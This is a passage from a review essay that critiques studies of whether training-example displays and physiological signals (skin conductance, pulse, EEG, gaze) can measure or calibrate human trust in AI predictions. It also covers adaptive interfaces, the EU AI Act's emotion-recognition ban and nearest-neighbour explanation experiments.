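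It doesn't fully explain why good precedents would stop helping when the stated accuracy is 55%. Participants may have dismissed a model that was barely better than chance and paid little attention to its display. Or the displays may have been worse. The two accuracy levels came from different networks, so the influential pipes would differ too, and the weaker network's may have looked less like the pipe in question. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing identical plots with different stated accuracies.

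The top-ten display raised trust in the good model without detectably raising it in the poor one, so the gap in trust probably widened in favor of the good model. A display that simply persuaded people would have raised trust in both. The result is consistent with better overall calibration, although Zhou and colleagues present the increase as a way to "boost" trust and don't discuss calibration.

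The ratings can't show whether trust was at the right level, because no point on a rescaled 1-to-9 scale corresponds to being right 90% of the time. And 90% may have been the wrong target, because every prediction in the experiment was that a pipe would fail, and a model's accuracy on one kind of prediction can be very different from its overall accuracy.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 pipes fail in a year and that the model correctly classifies 90% of the pipes that fail and 90% of those that don't. It correctly predicts failure for 45 pipes, but it also predicts failure for 95 of the 950 that don't fail. Only 45 of its 140 failure predictions, or 32%, are right. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many pipes fail in a typical year, so the share of correct failure predictions could be much higher. But a participant who heard "90%" and trusted a failure prediction accordingly might have trusted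 it far too much.

The experiment did not measure case-by-case calibration, because Zhou and colleagues compared average trust between displays without separating right predictions from wrong ones. They also had too few tasks to separate them. Each participant saw only two predictions by the 90% model with each display, so if one prediction in ten was wrong, a participant would see an average of 0.2 wrong predictions per display.

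The paper doesn't report the participants' decisions either, so we don't know whether higher trust led to more reliance. Suppose it did, and the top ten led users to follow 85% of the model's predictions instead of 70%, whether or not they were right. If the model was right 90% of the time, the users' accuracy would rise from 66% to 78%. But they would also follow 85% of the wrong predictions instead of 70%, and would be no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

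### Skin conductance and pulse

Zhou and colleagues calculated 14 features from the skin-conductance recordings and 8 from the pulse recordings, then tested whether each one differed between displays or accuracy levels. With the 90% model, three features differed significantly between displays:

- the summed duration of skin-conductance responses (F(3,112) = 2.874, p = .039)
- the mean of the pulse peaks (F(3,120) = 4.705, p = .004)
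- the variance of the pulse peaks (F(3,120) = 4.961, p = .003)

All three signals were lower with both sets of pipes than with none. With the 55% model, displays made no significant difference to the signals or to trust. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the signals can indicate trust, and suggest that an interface could use them to track a user's trust automatically.

That conclusion requires the signals to change when trust changes. The table compares the signals with trust for the results above. A dash means Zhou and colleagues report no significant difference.

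| Comparison | Reported trust | Summed skin-conductance duration | Pulse peak mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten vs no pipes (90% model) | higher (p < .001) | – | – |
| Both sets vs no pipes (90% model) | higher (p < .004) | lower (p < .004) | lower (p = .001) |
| Top ten vs bottom ten (90% model) | higher (p < .001) | – | – |
| Both sets vs top ten (90% model) | – | – | lower (p = .005) |
| Both sets vs bottom ten (90% model) | – | – | lower (p = .001) |
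| 90% model vs 55% model | higher (p < .001) | – | – |

Trust and the signals agree in only one of the six rows. Showing the top ten pipes alone raised trust but had no significant effect on either signal. Adding the bottom ten lowered the pulse peaks but did not significantly change trust. Seeing twenty pipes seems to have affected the pulse, possibly because of the amount of information on the screen.

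The last row is the strongest evidence against using these signals to measure trust. Stated accuracy changed people's trust ratings with every display, so any signal that tracks trust should have changed clearly too. No skin-conductance or pulse feature differed significantly between the two models. Zhou and colleagues point to a trend towards lower values with the 90% model, and there may be an effect too small to detect. But a signal that shows no detectable change when people's ratings change this clearly would be of little use in an interface.

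The two signals also seem to conflict. Arousal should raise skin conductance but shrink the pulse waves. With both sets of pipes, skin conductance fell, which suggests that people were calmer, but the pulse peaks also shrank, which suggests that they were more aroused. Zhou and colleagues treat both decreases as signs of higher trust. The pulse result is also hard to interpret because they define the peak mean as the sum of all pulse values divided by the number of peaks. This isn't the average height of a peak unless "all pulse values" means only the values at the peaks.

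### How strong is the statistical evidence for the signals?

Zhou and colleagues predicted that the signals would correlate with trust, but they never calculated a correlation. They showed that some displays changed average trust and that one display changed some average signals. These effects could be separate, because the display with both sets might have raised trust in half the participants and relaxed the other half, and the averages would look the same as if trust had caused the change in signals. A direct test would be to check whether each participant's signal was lower in the tasks where they gave a higher trust rating, with the display and the stated accuracy held fixed.

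About a third of the recordings for the 90% model are also missing. Four displays, two rounds and 22 participants should give 176 recordings, but the degrees of freedom imply that the skin-conductance test used 116 and the pulse tests 124. Zhou and colleagues say they removed corrupted pulse data, but they don't explain the missing skin-conductance recordings. If people who fidgeted when uneasy lost more data, the remaining recordings would come disproportionately from people who stayed calm.

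The tests treat all these recordings as though each came from a different person, which could make the p-values too high or too low. Some people have more and longer responses than others whatever they are looking at. The tests count these differences between people as noise, which makes real effects harder to detect. But they also count one person's reactions to the same display in both rounds as separate evidence, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant.

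The number of features matters too. If 14 features were independent and none had any real link to the displays, the chance that at least one would come out significant at .05 is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51.$$

If the 14 tests were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result below p = .05 would be about half. The true chance is somewhat lower because the features overlap, since the area of a response depends on its duration and magnitude. Summed duration, at p = .039, is still far from the p < .004 that a strict correction for 14 tests would require. The two pulse results are stronger, because both would pass a correction for eight tests, but they describe the same peaks and so shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

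Zhou and colleagues don't report how long people took, so reading time could also have affected the results. Twenty extra pipes would probably slow people down and increase the summed duration, but it fell. That counts in favour of a real drop in arousal, unless the extra pipes helped people decide faster. But duration per second, the feature designed to allow for task length, showed no significant difference.

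### Earlier experiments by the same group

An earlier study makes the case for summed duration look stronger. In *End-User Development for Interactive Data Analytics* (2017), Zhou, Arshad and colleagues measured people's confidence in their decisions about water pipes. Twenty-six participants compared the performance curves of two simulated models, chose one, then set a budget for pipe inspections. In some tasks, shaded bands showed the uncertainty around each curve. Participants were more confident when the two bands did not overlap than when they did (p < .001).

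Summed durations were also longer with overlapping bands than with separate bands (p = .022) or no bands (p = .024). So in 2017 responses were longer when confidence was lower, and in 2019 they were shorter with a display that raised trust. The 2019 p-value of .039 for summed duration needs no correction for testing 14 features if you treat the effect as a prediction from the first study, but the 2019 paper's hypothesis doesn't single out any feature. The 2017 results were also marginal. They missed the original threshold of .017 and became significant only when Zhou and colleagues relaxed it to .025.

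Some tasks in the confidence study included a bar chart of how closely each pipe feature correlated with past failures. When the chart agreed with the models' performance, participants were more confident than in tasks without it (p = .008). The estimated area of their skin-conductance responses was also larger (p = .025), whereas it should have been smaller under the group's account.

Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect confidence from skin conductance and task time. For the tasks with uncertainty bands, the best classifier was right 72.2% of the time. But they had labelled two of the three kinds of task "high confidence", so always predicting "high" would be right 67% of the time. The reported percentages fit a total of 54 recordings. If that was the total, the best classifier got 39 right, and always predicting "high" would have got 36 right.

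The classifiers did better at distinguishing all three kinds of task, with a best result of 59.3% when guessing would give 33%. One classifier reached this figure using summed duration, but another matched it using only the time people took, so timing was as informative as the electrode signals for these tasks. The labels came from the kind of task and not from each person's own rating, so the classifiers were learning to recognise which task someone was doing.

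Mental effort could also explain the signals. Zhou, Arshad and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust*, had 42 people do similar budgeting tasks while remembering a number of three, five, seven or nine digits. A simulated assistant recommended a budget, and participants rated their trust in it. When the uncertainty bands overlapped, they trusted the assistant less with nine digits to remember than with three (p < .001). How a display affects trust can therefore depend on how much else the user has to think about, which the 2019 experiment didn't vary.

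The skin-conductance results appear in Chen's (2018) final report on the group's US Air Force project, *Trust Measurement using Multimodal Behavioral Analysis and Uncertainty-Aware Trust Calibration*. With overlapping bands, the summed magnitude of the responses rose with the number of digits participants had to remember (p = .008). Trust fell as the signal rose, so Chen concludes that such features can indicate changes in trust. But remembering nine digits takes effort, and effort raises skin conductance even if trust doesn't change. Similarly, a display that made the decision easier in the 2019 experiment might have lowered arousal whether or not it affected trust.

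The group had already measured reliance in its drinking-glass experiments. In a version with 22 participants that Chen describes, nearly all the people who trusted a monitor highly followed it at similar rates, while those with little trust varied much more in how often they followed it. Chen infers that estimating someone's trust requires several decisions. Each of the 2019 pipe-replacement tasks required a decision, so a similar analysis should have been possible.

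There is no sign yet of an independent replication. *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019), a short conference paper from three months before the full paper, reports the trust result in almost the same words, so it is best read as an early account of the same experiment. Its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, shows ten of the works that cite the short paper. None of their titles suggests a replication, but one could be among the citing works not shown, or could cite only the full paper.

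## How well do physiological signals reveal trust?

Software trained on body and brain signals can predict whether someone trusts a system, but only somewhat better than chance. The classifiers described below are correct about 70% to 80% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be correct about 50% to 67% of the time. Most of them learned to detect a proxy for trust, such as whether a system had been making mistakes.

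### Labels from how well the system worked

A classifier needs examples labelled "trust" and "distrust". In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) obtained them by making a simulated car's obstacle sensor fail. They analysed data from 45 people who wore an EEG headset and skin-conductance electrodes while playing the driver. In each trial, the sensor reported an obstacle or a clear road, the driver chose to trust or distrust the report, and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

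The researchers labelled all data from the reliable block "trust" and all data from the faulty block "distrust", regardless of what the driver had chosen. They justified this by citing several hundred online participants, whose choices had followed that pattern on average.

The general model used the same 12 features for everyone and was right about 71% of the time. Eleven of the 12 came from EEG, so the result is weak evidence about skin conductance. Based on the error rates, roughly 55% of the samples came from the faulty block, so always guessing "distrust" would have been right about 55% of the time.

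Akash and colleagues chose the features using 33 of the participants, then tested them on the other 12, with 73% accuracy. But they still trained a separate classifier for each of those 12 people on that person's own labelled data. The result therefore shows that the same features are useful for new people, but not that a classifier would work on someone whose data it wasn't trained on. Accuracy ranged from 55% for one participant to almost 100% for another.

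Two features of the design may have made these figures too high. Each driver's "trust" and "distrust" data came from different parts of the session, so a classifier could tell them apart using anything that had changed in between, such as tiredness. Half the drivers had the blocks in the opposite order, which balances out such changes in a group average but not in a classifier trained on one person. The samples were also one-second windows that overlapped by half a second. The researchers split them randomly into training and test sets, so many test samples shared half a second of signal with a training sample.

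Campagna, Chrysostomou and Rehm (2024), in *Investigating Electrodermal Activity for Trust Assessment in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, used skin conductance alone to assess trust. A robot arm handed each of 20 participants a beaker that supposedly held hazardous chemicals but actually held water. The robot performed well in two of the four runs and badly in the other two. The researchers trained four models on 14 of the participants and tested them on the other six. The best model was right 69% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

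That is a fair test of whether skin conductance can distinguish a good robot from a bad one. But the labels again came from the robot's performance, and an earlier study by the group had linked low trust to the robot coming too close. Most people would sweat more if a machine unexpectedly moved a beaker of chemicals towards them, even with no opinion of its reliability. The test set was also small, with 24 runs.

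### Labels from ratings and choices

Asking people how much they trust something avoids this problem. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, had 40 people each read 12 answers to health questions and rate them on a 13-item trust scale. They recorded eye movements, pupil size, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature. They split the ratings at the median into high and low trust, so guessing would score about 50%. They tested each classifier on a person left out of its training.

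The eye tracker alone gave the best result, 73%. Adding the body signals gave at most 72%. No body signal correlated significantly with trust.

Even the eye-tracking result may partly reflect how people filled in the trust scale. The scale was on the screen beside the text, and the researchers measured gaze there too. People who gave lower ratings moved their eyes around the scale more. If the classifier used those measurements, it was partly detecting a rating as the person gave it, which wouldn't help in an interface that didn't ask for ratings.

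Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, measured trust by whether people chose advice from an AI system or from a human. Sixty people made this choice while using an app for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and forty chose the AI. The best combined model predicted the choice with 83% accuracy from facial video and skin conductance recorded three to six seconds before the decision.

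The test set had only 12 decisions, though, so 83% means ten right. Eight of the 12 people had chosen the AI, so always guessing "AI" would have scored 67%. A model with a two-in-three chance of being right each time would get at least ten right about 18% of the time. The paper's baseline scored only 33% because it always guessed the less common answer, which makes the improvement look much larger than it was. Video alone also got ten right, so adding skin conductance did not improve accuracy.

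Choosing the AI over a human is also not quite the same as trusting the AI, because someone who distrusts both may pick the one they distrust less.

In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) tried to track trust as it changed. Ten people checked an automated system's reports of troop movements in satellite images, and their pay depended on their accuracy. Every 30 seconds they moved a slider to show their trust. The researchers gave them a definition of trust worded almost the same as Lee and See's. Each person worked with four versions of the system on four different days.

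The model treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes gradually over time and affects the EEG. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the slider ratings, compared with 0.36 for a model that treated every moment separately. At a correlation of 0.60, the estimates account for roughly a third of the variation in the ratings.

The researchers trained and tested the model on data from the same person, and the training data included runs from the same day as each test run. The model could therefore learn what a person's EEG looked like on a given day and predict that day's average trust. The reported results also used the whole recording to estimate trust at each point, including later data that a live interface would not have.

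| Study | People | What counted as trust | Result | Always giving the commoner answer | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | 45 | Sensor was in its reliable block | 71% | about 55% | Feature list only |
| Campagna and colleagues | 20 | Robot was performing well | 69% | about 50% | Yes, six people |
| Sun and colleagues | 40 | Rating above the median | 73%, from gaze alone | about 50% | Yes |
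| Shamszare and Choudhury | 60 | Chose the AI's advice over a human's | 83% | 67% | Yes, 12 people |
| Qin and colleagues | 10 | Position of a slider | correlation of 0.60 | – | No |

The two clearest tests on new people, by Campagna and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, scored around 70%. Only Campagna and colleagues used a signal from the body, and their labels were not ratings of trust. In the 2019 water-pipe experiment, people did rate their trust, but their skin conductance and pulse did not differ detectably between a model they trusted and one they didn't.

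### What else produces the same signals

A signal that tracks trust should rank systems in the same order as people's trust ratings do. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) tested this with music recommenders in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*. Thirty people used three recommenders that predicted whether they would like the next song, with accuracies of 80%, 50% and 20%. Participants reported more trust in the more accurate recommenders from the first ten songs onwards.

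The EEG did not consistently track trust. Theta waves (slow rhythms that other studies link to mental effort) were strongest with the 50% recommender, slightly weaker with the 20% one, and clearly weakest with the 80% one. The difference between the 50% and 20% recommenders could have been due to chance, although people trusted them to different degrees.

Uncertainty would explain this order better than distrust, because only the 50% recommender's predictions were uninformative. The 20% recommender was wrong 80% of the time, so participants could expect the opposite of what it predicted. A learning model fitted to their song ratings suggested that they did, expecting to enjoy a song more after this recommender predicted "dislike".

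Surprise also makes it harder to read trust from physiological signals. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had 24 people watch a simulated model identify letters. The model was either 60% or 90% accurate. An early brain response to the model's errors did not depend on its accuracy, contrary to what the researchers expected. A later response, half a second or more after the model's answer, was larger for errors made by the 90% accurate model.

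People had more reason to trust that model, but its errors were also rarer, and rare events tend to surprise people. In one of the four conditions, people with a larger late response reported less trust, the opposite of what the reliability result would suggest. Stites and colleagues acknowledge that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation. The method also averages responses over many trials, so it can't show whether someone trusts the prediction currently on the screen.

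Other researchers use the same body signals to infer different states. In *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals*, Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recorded skin conductance and pulse from 28 students who judged claims about climate change. They trained models to detect whether a student believed a claim and whether the student had seen it before. The best model was right 68% of the time, about as often as the trust classifiers. Engineers also use these signals to estimate workload and situational awareness, although the review by Sekkati and colleagues found them a doubtful measure of situational awareness. A user reading a long list of training examples might be working hard, recognising a case or doubting the prediction, and it would be hard to tell which from a finger sensor.

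The direction of the effect is also unsettled. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people put less trust in answers labelled as AI-generated, but their heart rate variability was higher while reading them, which usually indicates lower arousal. Their skin was also warmer. The paper interprets this as a sign of more stress in one passage and less in another.

### What one skin response can tell you

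As the earlier example of high readings showed, most signs of arousal can be false alarms even if distrust reliably causes arousal. Bayes' rule makes it possible to work this out for any signal. Suppose a user distrusts 20% of predictions. The skin responds in 70% of those trials and, for other reasons, in 40% of the rest. The probability of distrust after a response is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.4}=\frac{0.14}{0.46}\approx0.30.$$

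A response raises the probability of distrust from 20% to 30%, and no response lowers it to 11%.

These invented numbers are not too pessimistic. When Akash and colleagues tried their general feature list on 12 people, the classifiers flagged 79% of the "distrust" samples and 35% of the "trust" samples as distrust. At those rates, if a user distrusted a fifth of predictions, only 36% of the flags would be correct. The raw accuracy of 73% does not reflect this because about half the samples in the experiment were distrust.

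### Do context, more sensors and personal baselines help?

Supporters of trust sensing can reply that nobody would use one signal alone. An interface could combine several sensors, learn each user's normal readings and take the situation into account. All three should help in principle, and there is some evidence of how much.

The effect of adding sensors is easier to see in odds. A 20% chance of distrust is odds of 1 to 4. The skin response is 1.75 times as likely under distrust as under trust (70% divided by 40%), so it raises the odds to 1.75 to 4, which is the 30% above. A response from a second sensor that was equally good and made its errors independently would multiply the odds by 1.75 again, raising the chance to 43%. A third would raise it to 57%.

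Errors from sensors on the same body are often correlated. If a loud noise raises someone's skin conductance, it will probably also affect their pulse and pupils, so a second reading partly repeats the first. Sekkati and colleagues cite evidence that combining sensors improves estimates of people's mental states in general, but the results for trust are mixed. In Sun and colleagues' study, adding body signals to gaze did not improve the best score for telling high from low trust, but it raised the best score for sorting trust into three levels from 59% to 63%. The share of the variation in ratings that a model could predict also rose, from 25% to 35%.

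The evidence for personal baselines is stronger. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) notes that the relevant EEG features can vary a lot from person to person. When Akash and colleagues chose features separately for each driver, average accuracy rose from 71% to 79%. If a user distrusted a fifth of predictions, the error rates of these personal classifiers imply that 43% of distrust flags would be correct, up from 36%.

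Some of that gain may not be real, because the researchers chose each driver's features using the same data they used to test the classifier. A personal classifier also needs labelled examples of distrust from its user. The researchers got these in the laboratory by having every participant work with a faulty sensor for a while, but a hospital could hardly do this with its doctors.

Context could help more than either. If a prediction is known to be unreliable, the software might start from a 50% chance of distrust instead of 20%, and a skin response would then raise this to 64%. Knowing about the prediction would account for 30 points of that increase, and the sensor for only 14. The classifiers in the table used signals alone, so their results don't show how well combining signals with context would work.

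### Low trust is not the same as miscalibrated trust

Even a perfect trust sensor would give the same reading whether a user distrusts a wrong prediction or a right one. In the first case, the user's trust is well calibrated and the interface should not try to change it. In the second, the user needs a reason to accept the prediction. To respond correctly, the interface therefore also needs some information about whether the prediction is right.

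In the Bayes example, 30% of skin responses coincide with distrust. If the model is right 80% of the time and the user's distrust is unrelated to the model's errors, only 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of skin responses would mark a correct prediction that the user distrusts. An interface that tried to persuade the user after every response would push them toward a wrong prediction in a fifth of cases.

At best, an interface can estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong, for example with a well-calibrated probability. If it could identify errors with certainty, it would correct them. A good estimate is enough to show a warning with every doubtful prediction, without any physiological sensor. A sensor would be useful mainly for leaving out warnings that a user doesn't need, which matters if people start to ignore warnings they see too often.

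An interface that measures trust should help people calibrate it, but some proposals treat higher trust as the goal. Akash and colleagues found that their classifiers mistook trust for distrust more often than the reverse. They argue that this would probably do no harm, because the system's purpose would be to enhance trust. But an interface built on that reasoning would keep reassuring people who already trusted it, including those who trusted it too much. Sun and colleagues suggest that an interface could play down a text's AI label when a reader's eyes show signs of scepticism, particularly if the content is accurate. If the interface wrongly judged the content to be accurate, it would play down a warning for the readers most inclined to use it.

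### Interfaces that adapt to the user

Akash, McMahon, Reid and Jain (2020), in *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control*, designed a controller that adjusts how much a decision aid explains based on the user's estimated trust. In their experiments, a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised users whether to wear protective armour before going in. The robot could give only its recommendation or add more of the evidence behind it. More evidence helps people judge a recommendation, but takes time to read and adds to their workload.

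The controller can't observe trust or workload, so it estimates the probability that each is high. After every decision, it updates these estimates based on whether the user followed the recommendation and how long they took. It then calculates which level of explanation has the highest expected reward, with right decisions and quick ones earning more.

This simplified example uses invented numbers to show how the choice can change. Suppose the chance of a right decision depends on trust and on the explanation as follows, and that the effort of reading the long explanation counts the same as lowering that chance by 0.15.

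| | Trust is high | Trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Long explanation | 0.85 | 0.80 |

If the controller thinks there is an 80% chance that trust is high, the expected payoffs are

$$\text{short: } 0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.60=0.72$$

$$\text{long: } 0.8\times0.85+0.2\times0.80-0.15=0.69$$

and it gives the short explanation. If the user then rejects several recommendations and the probability falls to 30%, the payoffs become 0.645 and 0.665, and it switches to the long one. The real controller also takes into account how each explanation is likely to change the user's trust and workload later on.

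The researchers compared three versions of the controller with a decision aid that did not adapt, and found that adapting the explanations could improve the joint performance of human and machine. The payoff rewards right decisions, so raising trust in a bad recommendation does not increase it. That makes the payoff a better goal than enhancing trust. But the controller relied on behaviour and used neither EEG nor skin conductance, even though Akash, Reid and Jain had all worked on the 2018 classifier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that body signals would improve the adaptation.

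Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, also used behaviour alone and targeted miscalibration directly. In an online drone simulator, 116 people looked for potholes. At each point they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or inspect it themselves, and bad weather could make the automatic inspection less reliable.

Their method compares a user's choice with the better option. Suppose that in bad weather the drone finds 50% of potholes and the user finds 75%. A user who chooses the drone is acting as if it found more than 75%, so the software infers that they trust it too much and shows a cue to reconsider. In the experiment, these simple cues significantly improved people's choices when they trusted the drone too much.

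The method requires no sensor on the body, but like any test of calibration, it requires measures of how reliable the drone is in the current weather and how good the user is at the task. It can also misinterpret a user's choice. A tired user may let the drone do the work while knowing that it is missing potholes, and the software would classify this as excessive trust.

The disadvantage of measuring trust from behaviour is that the measurement comes late. By the time a doctor has followed a wrong diagnosis, the harm may be done. A body signal might give a few seconds' warning, which is the main argument for Shamszare and Choudhury's approach. Their model got ten answers right with data from three to six seconds before the decision, and nine with data from the final three seconds. To show that electrodes are worth the trouble, an experiment would have to compare an interface that uses both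 behaviour and body signals with one that uses behaviour alone, and count how often people followed wrong predictions and rejected right ones.

### Legal limits in the European Union

Employers in the EU may not be allowed to use such sensors. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, which covers physiological signals, faces and some kinds of behaviour. The ban has no exception for employees who consent, so the continuous consent that Sun and colleagues recommend would not be enough.

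It is less clear whether the ban covers trust. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, surprise and satisfaction, but not trust, and it does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. A company could argue that trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, and that its software therefore infers no emotion. That argument would be hard to defend if the software first detected stress or unease. It would be especially hard to defend for Shamszare and Choudhury's model, because one of its first steps is to score each face for happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. They suggest using such systems to support people at work.

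The safety exception might cover a system like Campagna and colleagues' robot, if the sensor were used to stop the arm from injuring someone. It is unlikely to cover an office tool that measures trust to help staff use a model more efficiently. According to the Commission's guidelines, even general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it. The legal definition that applies there is wider and includes systems that infer intentions from biometric data. It could cover a system that uses someone's face and skin to predict whether they are about to follow an AI's advice, even if trust is not an emotion. Okamura and Yamada's approach probably avoids these rules, since a record of which button someone pressed is not normally biometric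 data.

The Act's preamble gives partly scientific reasons for the restrictions. It lists the main shortcomings of emotion recognition as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", and the trust classifiers described here have the same weaknesses.

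## Do training examples help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Training examples sometimes help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. In one small experiment, they helped people catch a model's mistakes, mainly by showing that the model had also been wrong on similar cases. In a larger experiment, people who saw training examples seemed to follow the model more readily whether it was right or wrong, and they were no more accurate than people who saw only its prediction. The benefit depends largely on whether the examples contain evidence against a wrong prediction and whether people can recognise it.

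These experiments recorded people's decisions, so they test case-by-case calibration more directly than trust ratings or body signals can. But nearly all of them used training examples chosen by similarity rather than influence, so their results may not apply to influence displays.

### Neighbours that expose the model's mistakes

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 26 people one of two tasks. Half used census details, such as age, occupation and education, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read short online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. About three quarters of the participants had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts.

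Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction while thinking aloud. For eight cases, they also saw the two most similar training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. For the other eight, they saw how much each feature or word contributed to the prediction.

| Accuracy | Income task | Biography task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
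| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with prediction and labelled neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people saw similar training examples with their labels, they did better than either people or the model working alone. The evidence that they did better than people working alone is modest (p = 0.07 for income and p = 0.04 for biographies), and Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Participants can't have achieved this just by copying the closest example's label, because that would have made them right 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on biographies.

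The experiment suggests that labelled neighbours are better than feature weights. It doesn't show whether they are better than no explanation, because every condition included one.

Chen and colleagues' counts show where the improvement came from. This table gives the number of trials, summed over both tasks, in which participants' final answer was right.

| Model's record on the two neighbours | Model wrong on this case | Model right on this case |
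|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 | no such trials |
| Wrong on one | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Right on both | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |

Whenever the model was wrong on both neighbours, it was also wrong on the case itself, and participants nearly always found the right answer. When the model was wrong on the case but right on at least one neighbour, participants found the right answer in only 14 of 55 trials. The think-aloud recordings fit this explanation. Most participants who had started with the right answer became more confident in it when they saw that the model was wrong on both neighbours, and began explaining why it was mistaken.

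Two errors on neighbouring cases are much more informative than one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one type of case and 60% of another, and its errors on neighbouring cases are independent. It will be wrong on both neighbours 1% of the time for the first type and 16% for the second, so two errors are 16 times as likely where the model is weak. Exactly one error is less than three times as likely there (48% against 18%). But even where the model is weak, 84% of displays won't show two errors, so users who distrust a prediction only when they see two errors will miss most of the model's mistakes.

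The neighbours sometimes helped when the participant and the model had both been wrong. Participants found the right answer in 10 of 40 such trials with labelled neighbours, compared with 3 of 47 with feature weights. RAIR and RSR leave out these cases, so they would not reflect this benefit.

The advantage over the model probably depended on how often it was wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the models got wrong. On ordinary cases, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. In the income task, participants with labelled neighbours were right in 59 of the 65 trials where the model was right and 15 of the 39 where it was wrong. If they had behaved the same way with ordinary cases, their accuracy would have been about

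$$0.808\times\tfrac{59}{65}+0.192\times\tfrac{15}{39}\approx 0.807,$$

or almost exactly the model's own accuracy. The same calculation gives 75.8% for biographies, also about the same as the model. People would still do much better than they did alone, but they would gain nothing over accepting every prediction.

The warning also requires the model to make mistakes on its training data. If a neural network has learned its training set perfectly, it will predict every neighbour correctly and the warning will never appear. A designer could avoid this by getting the prediction for each example from a copy of the model trained without that example.

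People who know little about a task might benefit most, because noticing that the model was wrong twice takes no expertise. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for this, since the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with labelled neighbours. However, people picked for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have reached 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

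Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them. Ten preferred the neighbours and eleven preferred the feature weights, but seven of those eleven made better decisions with the neighbours.

### Neighbours without labels

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested neighbours as explanations with 274 people, mostly students and crowd workers. Participants identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They answered, saw an AI system's suggestion, then answered again. The system was right on seven of the 12 photographs.

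One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw a heat map of the pixels that most influenced it, a third saw the two most similar training photographs, and a fourth saw those photographs with heat maps on them. Casolin and colleagues left out the training photographs' labels so that the photographs would give people about as much information as the heat maps.

| Display | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
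|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heat map | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two neighbours | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Two neighbours with heat maps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw neighbours corrected more of their own mistakes (higher RAIR) than people who saw only the suggestion, but they also abandoned more of their right answers (lower RSR). Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points between the first and second answers, compared with 7.2 for people who saw only the suggestion. This is what you would expect if the photographs made the system more persuasive without helping people judge it.

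These differences are uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.9-point rise in RAIR runs from about −3 to +19 points. For the 9.5-point fall in RSR, it runs from just above 0 to about 19 points, with no correction for comparing several displays. Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw neighbours and reported an interval for their RSR of 1.0 to 24.6 points below that of the group that saw only the suggestion. The evidence that neighbours made people worse at resisting errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped people accept good advice.

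Individual participants' scores were also noisy. The system made only five mistakes, so each person's RSR was based on at most five photographs. Casolin and colleagues gave people with no relevant cases a score of 50%.

In a second task, participants tried to guess the system's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw neighbours guessed it 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only heat maps. The neighbours made it easier to see which species the system had chosen, but the results of the first task suggest that they did not help people recognise that the choice was wrong.

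### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies is that Chen and colleagues showed labels and Casolin and colleagues didn't. Users who don't see the true labels and the model's predictions can't tell when the model was wrong on both neighbours. That warning accounted for 20 of the 34 errors that Chen and colleagues' participants corrected or resisted.

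But adding labels might have done little for the bird photographs. For four of the system's five mistakes, both neighbours belonged to the wrong species it had suggested, so their true labels would have seemed to confirm the suggestion. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people did badly when a wrong prediction came with two correctly classified neighbours, giving 9 right answers in 33 trials.

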